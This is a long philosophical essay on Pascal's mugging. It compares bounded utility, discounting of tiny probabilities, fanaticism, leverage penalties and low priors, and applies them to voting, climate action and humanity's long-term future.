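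Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that the axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern used to justify maximising expected utility imply that utility is bounded. One of them, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then Y is better than some gamble between X and Z. If value is unlimited and X is a St Petersburg gamble, any chance of X, however small, has infinite expected utility. No gamble between X and Z is then worse than a Y of finite value, which violates continuity. Anyone who accepts expected utility maximisation because of these axioms, and applies them to every gamble she can describe, therefore has a reason to doubt that value is unlimited.

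Christiano has also proved impossibility results for unbounded utilities. One reply is that these results assume we can always combine an infinite list of gambles into a single gamble. Someone who gives vast payoffs extremely low probabilities may reject that assumption. Christiano doesn't find this reassuring. He says that if he strongly preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would not help to learn that B could never happen in the real world.

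### The main objection to a limit

Bounding utility is meant to make an agent ignore extremely unlikely rewards. *Against Expected Utility* argues that a bound is the wrong tool for this because it acts on the size of a reward and not on its probability, so the agent stops caring about large rewards even when they are very likely.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example with a fair coin. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would bring a person extremely close to her bound. One option gives her those 10¹⁰ years if the coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives her 10⁸⁰ years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The additional years add almost no value for her, so she gives them up to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

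Someone who favours a bound can reply that we are bad at imagining 10¹⁰ years, let alone 10⁸⁰, so we shouldn't trust our sense that the second is vastly better. Our confidence that more good is better without limit comes largely from small cases, such as saving 20 people instead of 10. On this view, extending it to 10⁸⁰ is a guess about what we value, and it is no firmer than a prior credence of 10⁻¹⁶, which is a guess about what is likely.

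Some people also find a limit plausible when they consider large worlds directly. Christiano says he might care twice as much about what happens in a universe of 10³⁰ people as in one of 10²⁰, but not 10¹⁰ times as much. He accepts that each life then matters less to him in the larger universe. He says he became unhappy with unbounded utilities after trying to work out how valuable it would be to accelerate technological progress, not because of his impossibility results. He found that he couldn't get coherent answers if value kept growing in proportion to population.

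This is a respectable reason to doubt that value is unlimited, though other people report the opposite intuition. It also concerns good outcomes, whereas Yudkowsky's stranger threatens mass killing. Refusing him requires a limit on how bad things can get, which is harder to accept.

A small doubt about the bound creates a problem similar to the one created by a floor under the credence. Many philosophers think a person who is unsure which theory of value is right should maximise expected utility across the theories, as she would if unsure about the weather. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she does this, and never goes against a preference that all her theories share, her overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If any theory with a positive weight is unbounded, so is the sum. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.999 to a bounded theory and 0.001 to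 one on which every happy day counts equally. If her credence in a promise of 10²² happy days is 10⁻¹⁶, the second theory alone makes the promise worth about 1,000 utils to her. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most credible, but then she ignores her doubts entirely.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton would keep the values and change the decision rule so that people treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero when deciding what to do. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. A person who ignores chances below one in 10 billion can refuse both Bostrom's mugger and the trillion-sided die. She can also admit that the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, which someone with a fitted prior cannot do.

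Smith objects to bounded utility because it doesn't tell people with unbounded values how to choose. He thinks rationality should help people pursue their aims without dictating those aims.

Kosonen's story shows why the decision rule may be less secure than it looks. Satan tells Pascal that he will toss a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for 50 years, and then he will return with the same offer. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. But the prize is so large that Pascal, who maximises expected utility, accepts.

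Here the long-run argument for maximising expected utility counts against the rule, because following the rule will almost certainly produce a billion years of torture and nothing else. The axioms still support the rule, but some of them are also open to question.

The main difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and the devil offers a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Counted as one outcome, this is well above the threshold. But if those years could go in 10 million slightly different, equally likely ways, each has a probability of one in 20 million, which is below it. Someone who ignores them all would judge the offer worthless.

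Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and cutting off the ends. With a threshold of one in a million, a person disregards an outcome at the good end if the chance of getting it or anything better is below one in a million. She disregards an outcome at the bad end if the chance of getting it or anything worse is below the same threshold. She can still use the disregarded outcomes to choose between prospects that are otherwise equal. She now counts all but a few of the best of the 10 million versions of the ten happy years, so she accepts the devil's offer. She still disregards the utopia, so she refuses the mugger with the die.

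The repaired rule, called tail discounting, gives strange results near the threshold. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, that prospect is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. The rule also allows some bets that look reckless. With a threshold of 0.00001, a person ignores any prize with that chance or less, but will give up any sure good for a large enough prize with a chance of 0.000011. Making the threshold vague might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable, but the vague region would still have to lie somewhere.

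### A money pump for people who ignore small chances

Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and Kosonen considers this an especially difficult problem for the approach. If X is better than Y, independence requires a 10% chance of X to be better than a 10% chance of Y, as long as the other 90% is the same in both cases.

Suppose a woman ignores chances below one in a million. She must choose between a 1 in 500,000 chance of saving a billion people and saving one person for certain. The long shot is above her threshold and saves 2,000 people on average, so she prefers it. Now suppose that either option will be available only if a ball drawn from an urn is red, which has a 10% chance of happening. Before the draw, the long shot has a 1 in 5 million chance of succeeding, so she ignores it and prefers the 10% chance of saving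 one person.

Someone can exploit this reversal by charging the agent for trades. She starts with the long shot, which applies only if the ball is red. Before the draw, she pays a small fee to exchange it for the safe option. If the ball is red, the long shot is above her threshold again, and she pays another fee to change back. If it isn't, she gets nothing from either option. Whatever the colour, she ends up where she would have been without trading, minus at least one fee.

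If she foresees this, she can avoid it by refusing the first trade. But foresight can also cost her money. Suppose she starts with the safe option and knows she can exchange it for the long shot later if the ball is red. She expects to make that exchange but doesn't want to, so she pays someone to take the offer away, even though she could have got the same result for free by declining the offer.

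One reply is that she should choose a plan at the start and stick to it. She keeps the safe option even after a red ball, although by then she thinks the long shot would be better. This stops the exploitation, but anyone she meets after the draw may find her choice hard to understand. DiGiovanni has an easier answer because he doubts most money-pump arguments anyway, but someone who relies on the axioms to justify expected utility can't use that answer.

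The claim that we should maximise expected utility has more theory behind it than the other three, but that theory does not necessarily make it firmer than a prior about sorcerers. The long-run argument for the rule favours breaking it in cases like Satan's coin, and the axioms that support the rule imply that utility is bounded. The rule and the values don't have to be less firm than the prior in general, only when probabilities are tiny and undisputed.

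### Paying the mugger

The remaining option is to give up the judgement that one should refuse. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. The main argument for it is that timid people have to let things they can't influence affect their choices in strange ways.

Suppose distant galaxies are equally likely to be full of happy people or empty. A doctor can give a patient one of two treatments. The first will give the patient three more good years if the galaxies are full and none if they are empty. The second will give her two more good years if they are empty and none if they are full. She can expect 1.5 more good years from the first treatment and 1 from the second, and neither affects anyone else.

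A doctor whose utility is bounded may still choose the second treatment. If the galaxies are full, utility is already close to its limit, and three more years add almost nothing. Yet this treatment is worse for the patient in expectation and better for nobody. Kosonen shows that bounded theories have this consequence in general when combined with the view that an outcome's value depends on the sum of people's well-being.

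Beckstead and Thomas extend the complaint to every timid theory. Consider three prospects, where q is less than a trillionth of p and N is a trillion times n:

| Prospect | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n lives | no lives | no lives |
| B | n lives | n lives | no lives |
| C | n + N lives | no lives | no lives |

Timid people must say that in some case like this, C is no better than B, because a slight fall in the chance of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size. Now suppose the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy and will exist with probability p whatever anyone does. Choosing B creates n lives with probability q. Choosing C creates a trillion times as many, with more than a trillion times the probability, so it seems absurd to say that C is no better.

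Wilkinson adds uncertainty about those distant lives. Suppose a timid woman prefers a modest sure benefit to a long shot with a much higher expected value, and would prefer it whatever she learned about distant galaxies. If she is uncertain enough about how much value those galaxies contain, the long shot may give the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. In that case, she should prefer the long shot before she learns anything about the galaxies. Yet she knows that she would change her mind after reading their complete history, whatever it contained.

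But reckless people also know in advance how they will change their minds, whatever they learn. Suppose a woman holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble, and someone offers to exchange it for a ticket in a second, independent St Petersburg gamble that pays 1 util less. She prefers her own ticket, because it gives a better chance of every level of winnings. Once she learns what it has won, however, she will want to exchange it, since any finite prize is worth less than the second gamble.

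Jeffrey Sanford Russell examined these arguments for fanaticism and came to a similar conclusion. In their general form, the principles behind the arguments count against fanaticism, and only restricted versions support it. He found every consistent position strange. The arguments therefore give someone who is sure she should refuse the mugger no clear reason to change her mind, though they show that refusing commits her to something strange.

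### The pursuit of infinite value

Paying muggers who promise finite rewards also leads to giving up any finite good for any chance of an infinite payoff, which is worse. This follows because a reckless person prefers any chance of a large enough finite payoff to a given sure finite good, and an infinite payoff is better still.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to create a magnificent finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure makes them more certain that they will never succeed, but they continue because they are never completely certain.

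One reply is that this would rarely change what people do now, because a flourishing civilisation is the best way to create a large finite amount of value and probably also the best way to discover how to create an infinite amount. But the reasons for our choices would be bizarre. The main reason to quit smoking would be the tiny chance of living until somebody discovers how to make life infinitely good, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

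Someone who is prepared to pay can also question the judgement against paying. We have trouble imagining huge numbers, and when a stranger makes an enormous promise we suspect a trick, a hallucination or an error in our own reasoning. Our reluctance may come from these suspicions even when we are meant to set them aside in the example. If so, the judgement is less secure than it feels, and paying for DiGiovanni's die roll might be reasonable. But this reply also helps the person with a low prior. If suspicion explains the reluctance, people are sure only that they shouldn't believe muggers, and she can agree with that while accepting the die roll.

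### What a refusal reveals

A person's refusal shows only that the probability of the promise multiplied by its value is too small, not which of the two is small. Suppose Cara and Dan both refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises 10¹⁸ happy days. Cara refuses because she has a low prior that he is honest, and Dan refuses because he has capped his utility at 10¹⁴.

| | Chance that he is honest | Value of the promise if he is | Product |
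|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁸ utils | 0.01 utils |
| Dan | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ utils | 0.01 utils |

Both refuse to give up a wallet worth 1 util, but would pay if the mugger asked for less than a hundredth of a util. They respond to this promise identically at every price, so nobody could tell from their responses which one doubts the mugger and which one cares less about the reward.

To distinguish them, we need other choices. The next table adds Fay, who has Dan's credence and Cara's values but ignores probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰.

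| Choice | Cara (low prior) | Dan (capped utility) | Fay (ignores tiny chances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 util for the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Pay 1 util for a proven 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Exchange 10¹⁵ happy days for certain for an even chance of 10¹⁸ | exchanges | declines | exchanges |

The second choice is a version of DiGiovanni's die and separates Cara from the others. The third separates Dan from Fay. Dan has already reached his cap with 10¹⁵ happy days, so he would gain nothing by risking them.

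The comparison assumes that a happy day is worth the same however someone gets it. If Cara valued days given by sorcerers differently from days won on a die, we could no longer infer her credence from her choices. Savage needed a similar assumption to recover a person's probabilities from her preferences.

Someone deciding how to revise her views can use the table in the same way. If she is sure she would refuse all three offers, she has a reason to consider a cap. If she would pay for the proven chance, a low prior fits her better. Many people won't have a firm view about the second and third offers, and they can't work out which revision to make from their certainty about the first.

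DiGiovanni thinks even firm answers would not settle the matter. Someone who caps her utility because she wants to refuse the die reasons backwards, just like someone who lowers her prior to keep her wallet. Her utility function should represent how much she values outcomes, and he asks how it can do that if she chose it to justify a decision she had already made. He recommends asking directly whether turning the universe into a utopia is a trillion times better than saving a life, and thinking about what makes lives and utopias valuable.

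She may conclude that it isn't, which gives her a reason to refuse that she could have found without hearing of the mugger. If she concludes that it is, she can't change that answer just because she dislikes paying. She also shouldn't start ignoring probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ just because the die has a trillion sides.

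## How the priors respond to evidence and to ordinary long shots

A prior low enough to justify refusing the mugger applies to every other claim that someone can affect a vast number of people, including claims with good evidence. Yudkowsky wrote two stories about a person who keeps such a prior whatever happens.

### The portal and the equations

A man offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The woman he asks puts the chance of this at about one in a googolplex and refuses. His clothes turn into black robes, and a gap opens in the sky, showing him seated at a keyboard. She hears people screaming in the next street, so they evidently see it too. She now accepts that he has extraordinary powers, but she remains certain that he won't save a googolplex people. He offers to rearrange the planets as further evidence, but she says nothing could convince her. He then vanishes with the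 button that would have saved those people.

A few days later, at the physics institute where she works, a colleague shows her simple equations that explain dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The equations fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. But if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computers and create about a googolplex people, unless humanity destroys itself first. This would mean that people alive today can affect a googolplex others, so she concludes that the equations are false. Her colleague suggests that the effects of the woman's own acts might cancel out exactly. The woman replies that only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so each person's share of the influence is unlikely to be below one in ten trillion. A ten-trillionth of a googolplex is still far more people than her prior allows her to affect.

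A fitted prior is harder to defend in the case of the equations. Someone might not mind being wrong about sorcerers, but here they have let a judgement about whether to give a man five dollars override the data about dark energy.

### How much evidence it would take

If the prior odds of affecting N lives are 1 to N, it takes log₂ N bits of evidence to make them even.

| Lives at stake | Bits needed for even odds |
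|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| 10⁵⁰ | 166 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 266 |
| a googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

Yudkowsky wrote that a claim about 10⁵⁰ future lives needs "just 166 bits" of evidence. A reader questioned the word "just" because 166 completely independent bits is a lot for a novel argument, and Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who correctly names 50 random digits provides that much evidence in under a minute, but an argument seldom does, because a single mistake can undermine all its steps at once.

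No human could receive the evidence needed for a googolplex. Suppose a person's eyes send her brain a million signals a second for a century, about 3 × 10¹⁵ in all, and each signal has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong. Each signal can then supply at most 40 bits. Even if all the signals were independent, the total would be about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ bits, too little by a factor of more than 10⁸³.

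The practical limit is far lower, because she might hallucinate the whole experience. If the chance of hallucinating a particular scene is 10⁻³⁰, that scene can't supply more than about 100 bits of evidence, however vivid it is. No evidence a person could live to see would distinguish a prior of one in a googolplex from a prior of zero.

### Evidence that changes the choice and not the belief

Yudkowsky gives the same partial answer he gave for the leverage penalty. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion, such as a portal, can change what she does even if she still disbelieves the mugger.

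The same is true of a fitted prior of k/N. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L raises the value of the promise from k to about k × L, whatever N is, so she pays once L exceeds c/k. With a steeper prior of k/N², the promise is worth only k × L/N. If k and c are both 1, then after seeing the portal she pays for promises of up to a billion utils and refuses anything larger, including the googolplex that the woman in the story refused.

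The linear prior has the opposite weakness. Someone who revised her prior as little as possible set k equal to c, so any evidence at all in the mugger's favour will make her pay. If he correctly guesses her birth month, which one liar in twelve would do by luck, the expected value of his promise rises to twelve times what is in her wallet. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* counts it as a merit of the linear prior that a real Dark Lord of the Matrix would only have to offer "a little proof", but a competent conjuror could offer that much too. To resist card tricks and still respond to a hole in the sky, she would have to set k perhaps a million times lower than c, and her original refusal gives her no reason to do that.

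This answer is less help to the physicist, who has to decide what to believe. Under a leverage penalty she can accept her colleague's equations, provided she is almost certain that humanity will die out before it can use them, since then nobody can affect a googolplex people. But she has no more evidence that humanity will die out in time than she had against the equations.

Yudkowsky would respond to the portal by revising his prior. His mugger objects, using Good's device of imaginary results. If a portal would make Yudkowsky take the offer seriously, and no experience can have a likelihood ratio above some finite limit, then his prior can't be as low as he claims. Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent, but defends it on the grounds that nobody can work out everything that follows from their beliefs. A mathematician might give a theorem a probability of 50%, then raise it to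 91% when someone shows her a lemma that connects it to her axioms. He thinks a real portal would similarly reveal an error in his reasoning, but that imagining one reveals nothing.

A short calculation shows that the incoherence is large. Suppose he thinks he has a one in a billion chance of seeing the portal, and expects that if he saw it, he would give the promise a credence of 1%. To be coherent, his credence in the promise today must be at least 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻¹¹, which is enough to make him pay now for a googolplex lives. A person with limited time may have to accept some incoherence, but that is awkward for someone who adopted a prior to make their judgements consistent.

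### Priors of exactly zero

Some defenders of low priors assign zero probability to infinite rewards, or to finite rewards above a cutoff. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, so no finite amount of evidence can raise them from zero.

Michael St. Jules, a participant in an online discussion of such priors, asks the defender to imagine waking up in what looks like the biblical heaven, with many of the details right. Even after millennia there, she must give a probability of zero to its lasting forever. In his other example, which involves no miracles, humanity spreads through space and finds that all the evidence for an end to the universe was badly mistaken. It passes the edge of what we can observe today and goes further than any particular finite model allowed. People with such priors must still be certain that the expansion will eventually stop.

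The defender replied that in the apparent heaven he would think it much more likely that he had gone insane. St. Jules agreed that this explanation would deserve much of the weight, but not all of it. It works poorly for the settlers, who have lived in space all their lives and have only revised their physics. The defender also pointed out that, as far as he knew, anyone travelling slower than light can reach only a finite part of the universe. St. Jules had meant a universe in which the reachable part keeps growing. He added that even a bounded region could produce infinite value if our descendants lived in it forever.

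The defender loses less here than St. Jules suggests. Suppose she assigns zero probability to heaven lasting forever but thinks the chance that it lasts at least n years falls as 1/n². After 10,000 years, she expects about 10,000 more, and after a million years, about a million more. She can therefore learn that heaven is very durable, make long plans and enjoy herself. She only has to deny that it will last forever, which no finite amount of experience could show her.

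A cutoff on finite rewards causes worse problems. A woman who gives zero probability to anyone delivering more than 10¹⁵ happy days would still do so after someone had delivered them. She would also accept a penny now in return for agreeing to give up everything she owns if someone ever delivers them. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* uses a similar bet against people who round small chances down to zero. Someone who ignores chances of one in 20 or less would repeatedly bet on a 20-sided die that wins him a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and loses him a fortune on a 20. He thinks he can't lose, but he will probably be ruined within 20 rolls.

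Regularity, which forbids such zeros, is controversial. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) suggests that it may be overconfident to give zero probability to the future's having at least value v, for any finite v, but that it is less obviously overconfident to give zero probability to a particular probability distribution over those values. The defender could use this distinction to allow that a stranger might deliver any finite reward, while giving zero probability to the hypothesis that his chance of delivering stays the same as the reward grows. Her credence that he will deliver would then have no positive minimum, but she would not have to be certain that any particular promise is false.

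Wilkinson also mentions the view that a person's evidence includes everything she knows. If she knows that nobody will ever hand out unlimited happiness, the probability of it on her evidence is zero. This seems natural to say about a man in an alley. She might stop knowing it if the sky opens, and the probability could then rise above zero. But the probability is zero only if she does know that the man is lying, and wanting to keep her wallet doesn't show that she knows this.

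### Voting and the climate

Voting is a long shot that many people consider reasonable. Suppose 10 million people are voting and the better candidate's victory would be worth one happy day to each of them. Polls put her share between 45% and 55%, with every result in that range equally likely. That leaves about a million possible totals, so the chance that one more vote will break a tie is about one in a million. A coin toss would settle half of those ties in her favor anyway, so the extra vote is worth an expected five happy days and takes an hour.

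A prior strict enough to resist the mugger can still allow someone to vote for the small chance of doing great good. With a linear prior and k equal to 0.01 happy days, a voter starts with a credence of 10⁻⁹ that her vote will bring about 10 million happy days. Raising this to one in a million takes ten bits of evidence. With a prior of 1/N², reaching one in a million takes 27 bits. Past results, polls and the rules for counting votes provide far more evidence than that. The mugger's victim has nothing comparable, since she has never seen anyone else receive the happy days they were promised.

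The leverage penalty does not rule out voting, even though all five million people on the winning side of an election decided by a single vote could have changed the result. Only about one election in a million is that close, so there are about five decisive voters per election on average, each of whom affects 10 million people. Each person is therefore affected by about five decisive voters on average, which is below Yudkowsky's limit of 100.

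*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises the harder case of global warming. Any solution would affect the billions or trillions of people who will live over the coming centuries. A prior of 1/X for affecting X people therefore seems to imply that humanity should start out believing it has only about a one in a trillion chance of being able to do anything about the climate. Gwern considers this unduly pessimistic. The same objection applies to the prior he goes on to recommend, which also falls in proportion to the stakes.

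However, one in a trillion is only the starting point, and 40 bits of evidence will bring it to even odds. Measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat can supply that many bits, because they don't all depend on one argument. The figure also depends on counting humanity as a single person. If 8 billion people together decide the fates of a trillion, there is one decider for every 125 people affected, so the leverage penalty is small. This second reply doesn't work for a fitted prior that depends only on the size of the benefit, but the first is enough.

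### A very large future

Some cases fall between voting and Pascal's mugging, such as efforts to protect a future containing an enormous number of lives. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000. She can pay for bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow blissful minds to exist indefinitely.

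Yudkowsky argues that a leverage penalty still allows belief in large stakes of an ordinary physical kind. He supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. Only about 10¹¹ people have lived on Earth, and he puts the prior probability that they are responsible for all that future life at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this takes 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks a person can get by looking around the room, because almost nobody else in such a universe would see what an inhabitant of Earth sees. Believing that she is also one of, say, 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving that future takes only another 23 bits, since those people are one in 10 million of everyone who has lived.

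But looking around the room shows her only that she lives on Earth at an early date, and she would see the same room whether humanity was about to die out or had the large future ahead of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, on which the penalty depends, her early date favours the short future by a factor of about 10⁶⁹. If she started with even odds between the two futures, her credence in the large one falls to 10⁻⁶⁹, and its expected size falls to 10¹¹ centuries of life.

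Under the leverage penalty, an act that made the large future one millionth more likely would still be worth something like 100,000 centuries of life. Work on preventing extinction therefore remains worthwhile, but it loses most of the advantage it seemed to have over everything else. Steeper priors reduce its value much more. With a prior of 1/N², a future of 10⁸⁰ lives starts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ and contributes almost nothing unless someone finds several hundred bits of evidence for it. A cutoff at 10¹⁵ excludes that future altogether.

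Someone could avoid this by applying her fitted prior only to promises from strangers, which would be a natural restriction because it was a stranger she refused. But she would then have to give up the argument from the possibility of choosing, which needs a prior that keeps expectations finite whatever the source of the large payoff.

### Is a credence of 1% enough?

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. If one credible model implies a vast future, it hardly matters that the other 99% of a person's credence goes to models that don't, unless an equally vast danger cancels the benefit. The same reasoning set a minimum for the victim's credence. Chappell nevertheless dismisses muggers by giving their claims a vanishingly low credence, and he regards scenarios about humanity's future as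 far more credible.

The philosopher David Thorstad replied in December 2025, in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He calls it a gambit to give a strong claim a "nontrivial" probability without new evidence and then argue from the size of the stakes. Anyone can invent more such claims. In a "time of carols", for example, somebody ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols endlessly. Thorstad would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probabilities of incompatible scenarios can't add up to more than 1, so most of them must be very low, and he thinks people should start with a very low probability unless they have an argument for a higher one.

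His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he breaks into four claims: the risk of an existential catastrophe is now perhaps 10% to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million years or even a billion. He sees no obvious reason to give all four together a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

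Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, and that he had used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He also objected to the burden of proof, saying that Thorstad can't assume everybody should start from Thorstad's priors. Another reader noted that the two scenarios differ because people want to survive and will try to make the world safer, while few will ever work towards a time of carols.

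Thorstad is right that the stakes can't justify the probability. His argument from incompatible scenarios also doesn't depend on any choice, so it provides support that a fitted prior lacks. But it doesn't show which scenarios should get the low probabilities. At most 100 incompatible scenarios can each have a 1% chance, and the time of perils might be one of them.

He adds that anyone who uses the gambit repeatedly will run out of zeros, but that depends on the probabilities. Twelve successive steps at 1% each reduce 10⁵⁰ lives to an expected 10²⁶, while twelve at 10⁻⁵ each reduce them to 10⁻¹⁰. Thorstad's low priors are useful against claims about a future whose size is physically limited, but even a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is far too high to offset the number of lives that Yudkowsky's stranger threatens.

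### When moderate assumptions give infinite expectations

A commenter on Chappell's post first thought that a 10% credence in a very long future was less modest than it looked. If the risk of extinction is one in 1,000 in the fiftieth century and halves every century after that, it falls to about 10⁻¹⁸ by the hundredth, which seems far too confident. He then realised that the risk could fall much more slowly. If it is 1/N in century N, or 2% in the fiftieth, the chance of surviving N centuries falls as 1/N, and the expected number of centuries is infinite. If the risk is 2/N, or 4% in the fiftieth, the expected number is finite. A prior that keeps expectations finite therefore requires a definite view about the difference between a 2% and a 4% risk 50 centuries from now, and nobody could defend that view by appealing to the intuition that we shouldn't hand the mugger our wallet.

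Wilkinson reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. He supposes that humanity spreads into clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found another, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Each year of a cluster's existence is equally likely to be good or bad on average. When the two rates are equal, the probability density of a total value v is roughly

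p(v) = a / |v|^1.5

for large totals, where a is a constant. Whenever the total grows by a factor of 100, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of only 10. The good outcomes then contribute an infinite amount to the expectation and the bad ones contribute an infinite negative amount, so the expected value is undefined.

Any positive credence in this model makes the expected value of every option undefined. We can't even use expected value theory to conclude that two breakfast cereals are equally good when they lead to exactly the same prospects. Making good outcomes more likely than bad ones doesn't help, and neither does doubting that growth can continue forever, unless we are certain that it can't.

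The model contains no sorcerers and nobody asking for money, so it is harder to give it a probability of zero. A leverage penalty makes the expectation finite by multiplying the density by a further 1/v, which raises the exponent from 1.5 to 2.5. The penalty reflects how rare people as early as us would be in a large future. But self-indication cancels the penalty, so giving it even 1% credence makes the expectation undefined again. Wilkinson keeps the credences unchanged and proposes a stronger version of expected value theory that can compare such prospects.

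### Five priors and three tests

The table compares five priors. "Strong evidence" means evidence like the portal's, with a likelihood ratio of about a billion. The test is whether such evidence can make a person pay for a promise of any size.

| Prior | Refuses every mugger | Strong evidence can make her pay | Permits voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fitted prior, k/N | Yes, at the price it was fitted to | Yes | Yes |
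| Zero beyond a cutoff | Yes, if the cutoff is low enough | Not above the cutoff | Yes |
| Leverage penalty | Only with a complexity penalty and no doubt about self-sampling | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normal curve from experience | Only if errors grow with the claim | Hardly ever | Yes, if it describes expected values |

Under the linear fitted prior, a mugger succeeds if he lowers his price below k. She pays after seeing the portal if k is more than a billionth of the cost. Her belief barely changes when the promise is vast. Ordinary evidence about elections is enough to justify voting.

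**Zero beyond a cutoff.** Promises above the cutoff are worth nothing to an agent with this prior. To refuse the mugger's smaller promises too, she needs a cutoff as low as a bound on utility would have to be, which for Bostrom's Pascal was 10¹⁶ utils. She can still vote, because the 10 million happy days at stake are far below that cutoff, but no evidence will ever persuade her that a benefit is above it.

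Even with a complexity penalty added, the leverage penalty fails if she has any doubt about self-sampling or if the population is infinite. The portal's 30 bits of evidence are enough to make her pay when the story takes up to about 30 bits to describe. A 100-bit story starts out too improbable for the portal to make her pay, although a longer series of miracles would.

The agent with the **complexity penalty** pays a mugger who promises a googolplex lives before she sees any evidence, because the number is easy to describe. But she is also the only one of the five who could come to believe a promise of that size if it were true. A story that takes 200 bits to describe needs about 200 bits of evidence, and a mugger with real powers could supply them by correctly naming 61 random digits.

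**Normal curve from experience.** Karnofsky's formula heavily discounts a large claim only if the claim's likely error grows with its size. Precise measurements can move this prior as long as their errors also follow a bell curve. But real evidence is sometimes completely wrong. If one observation in a billion is a hallucination or a fraud, a result 10 standard deviations above the mean is far more likely to be false than true, so the portal does not convince her. Whether she votes depends on what the curve describes. If it describes actual results, with a standard deviation of one happy day, the chance of bringing about 10 million happy days has more than 20 trillion zeros after the decimal point, and she stays at home. If it describes expected values, the formula reduces her estimate of five happy days to 5/26 of a day, or about four and a half hours, which is still worth an hour's trip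 to the polling station.
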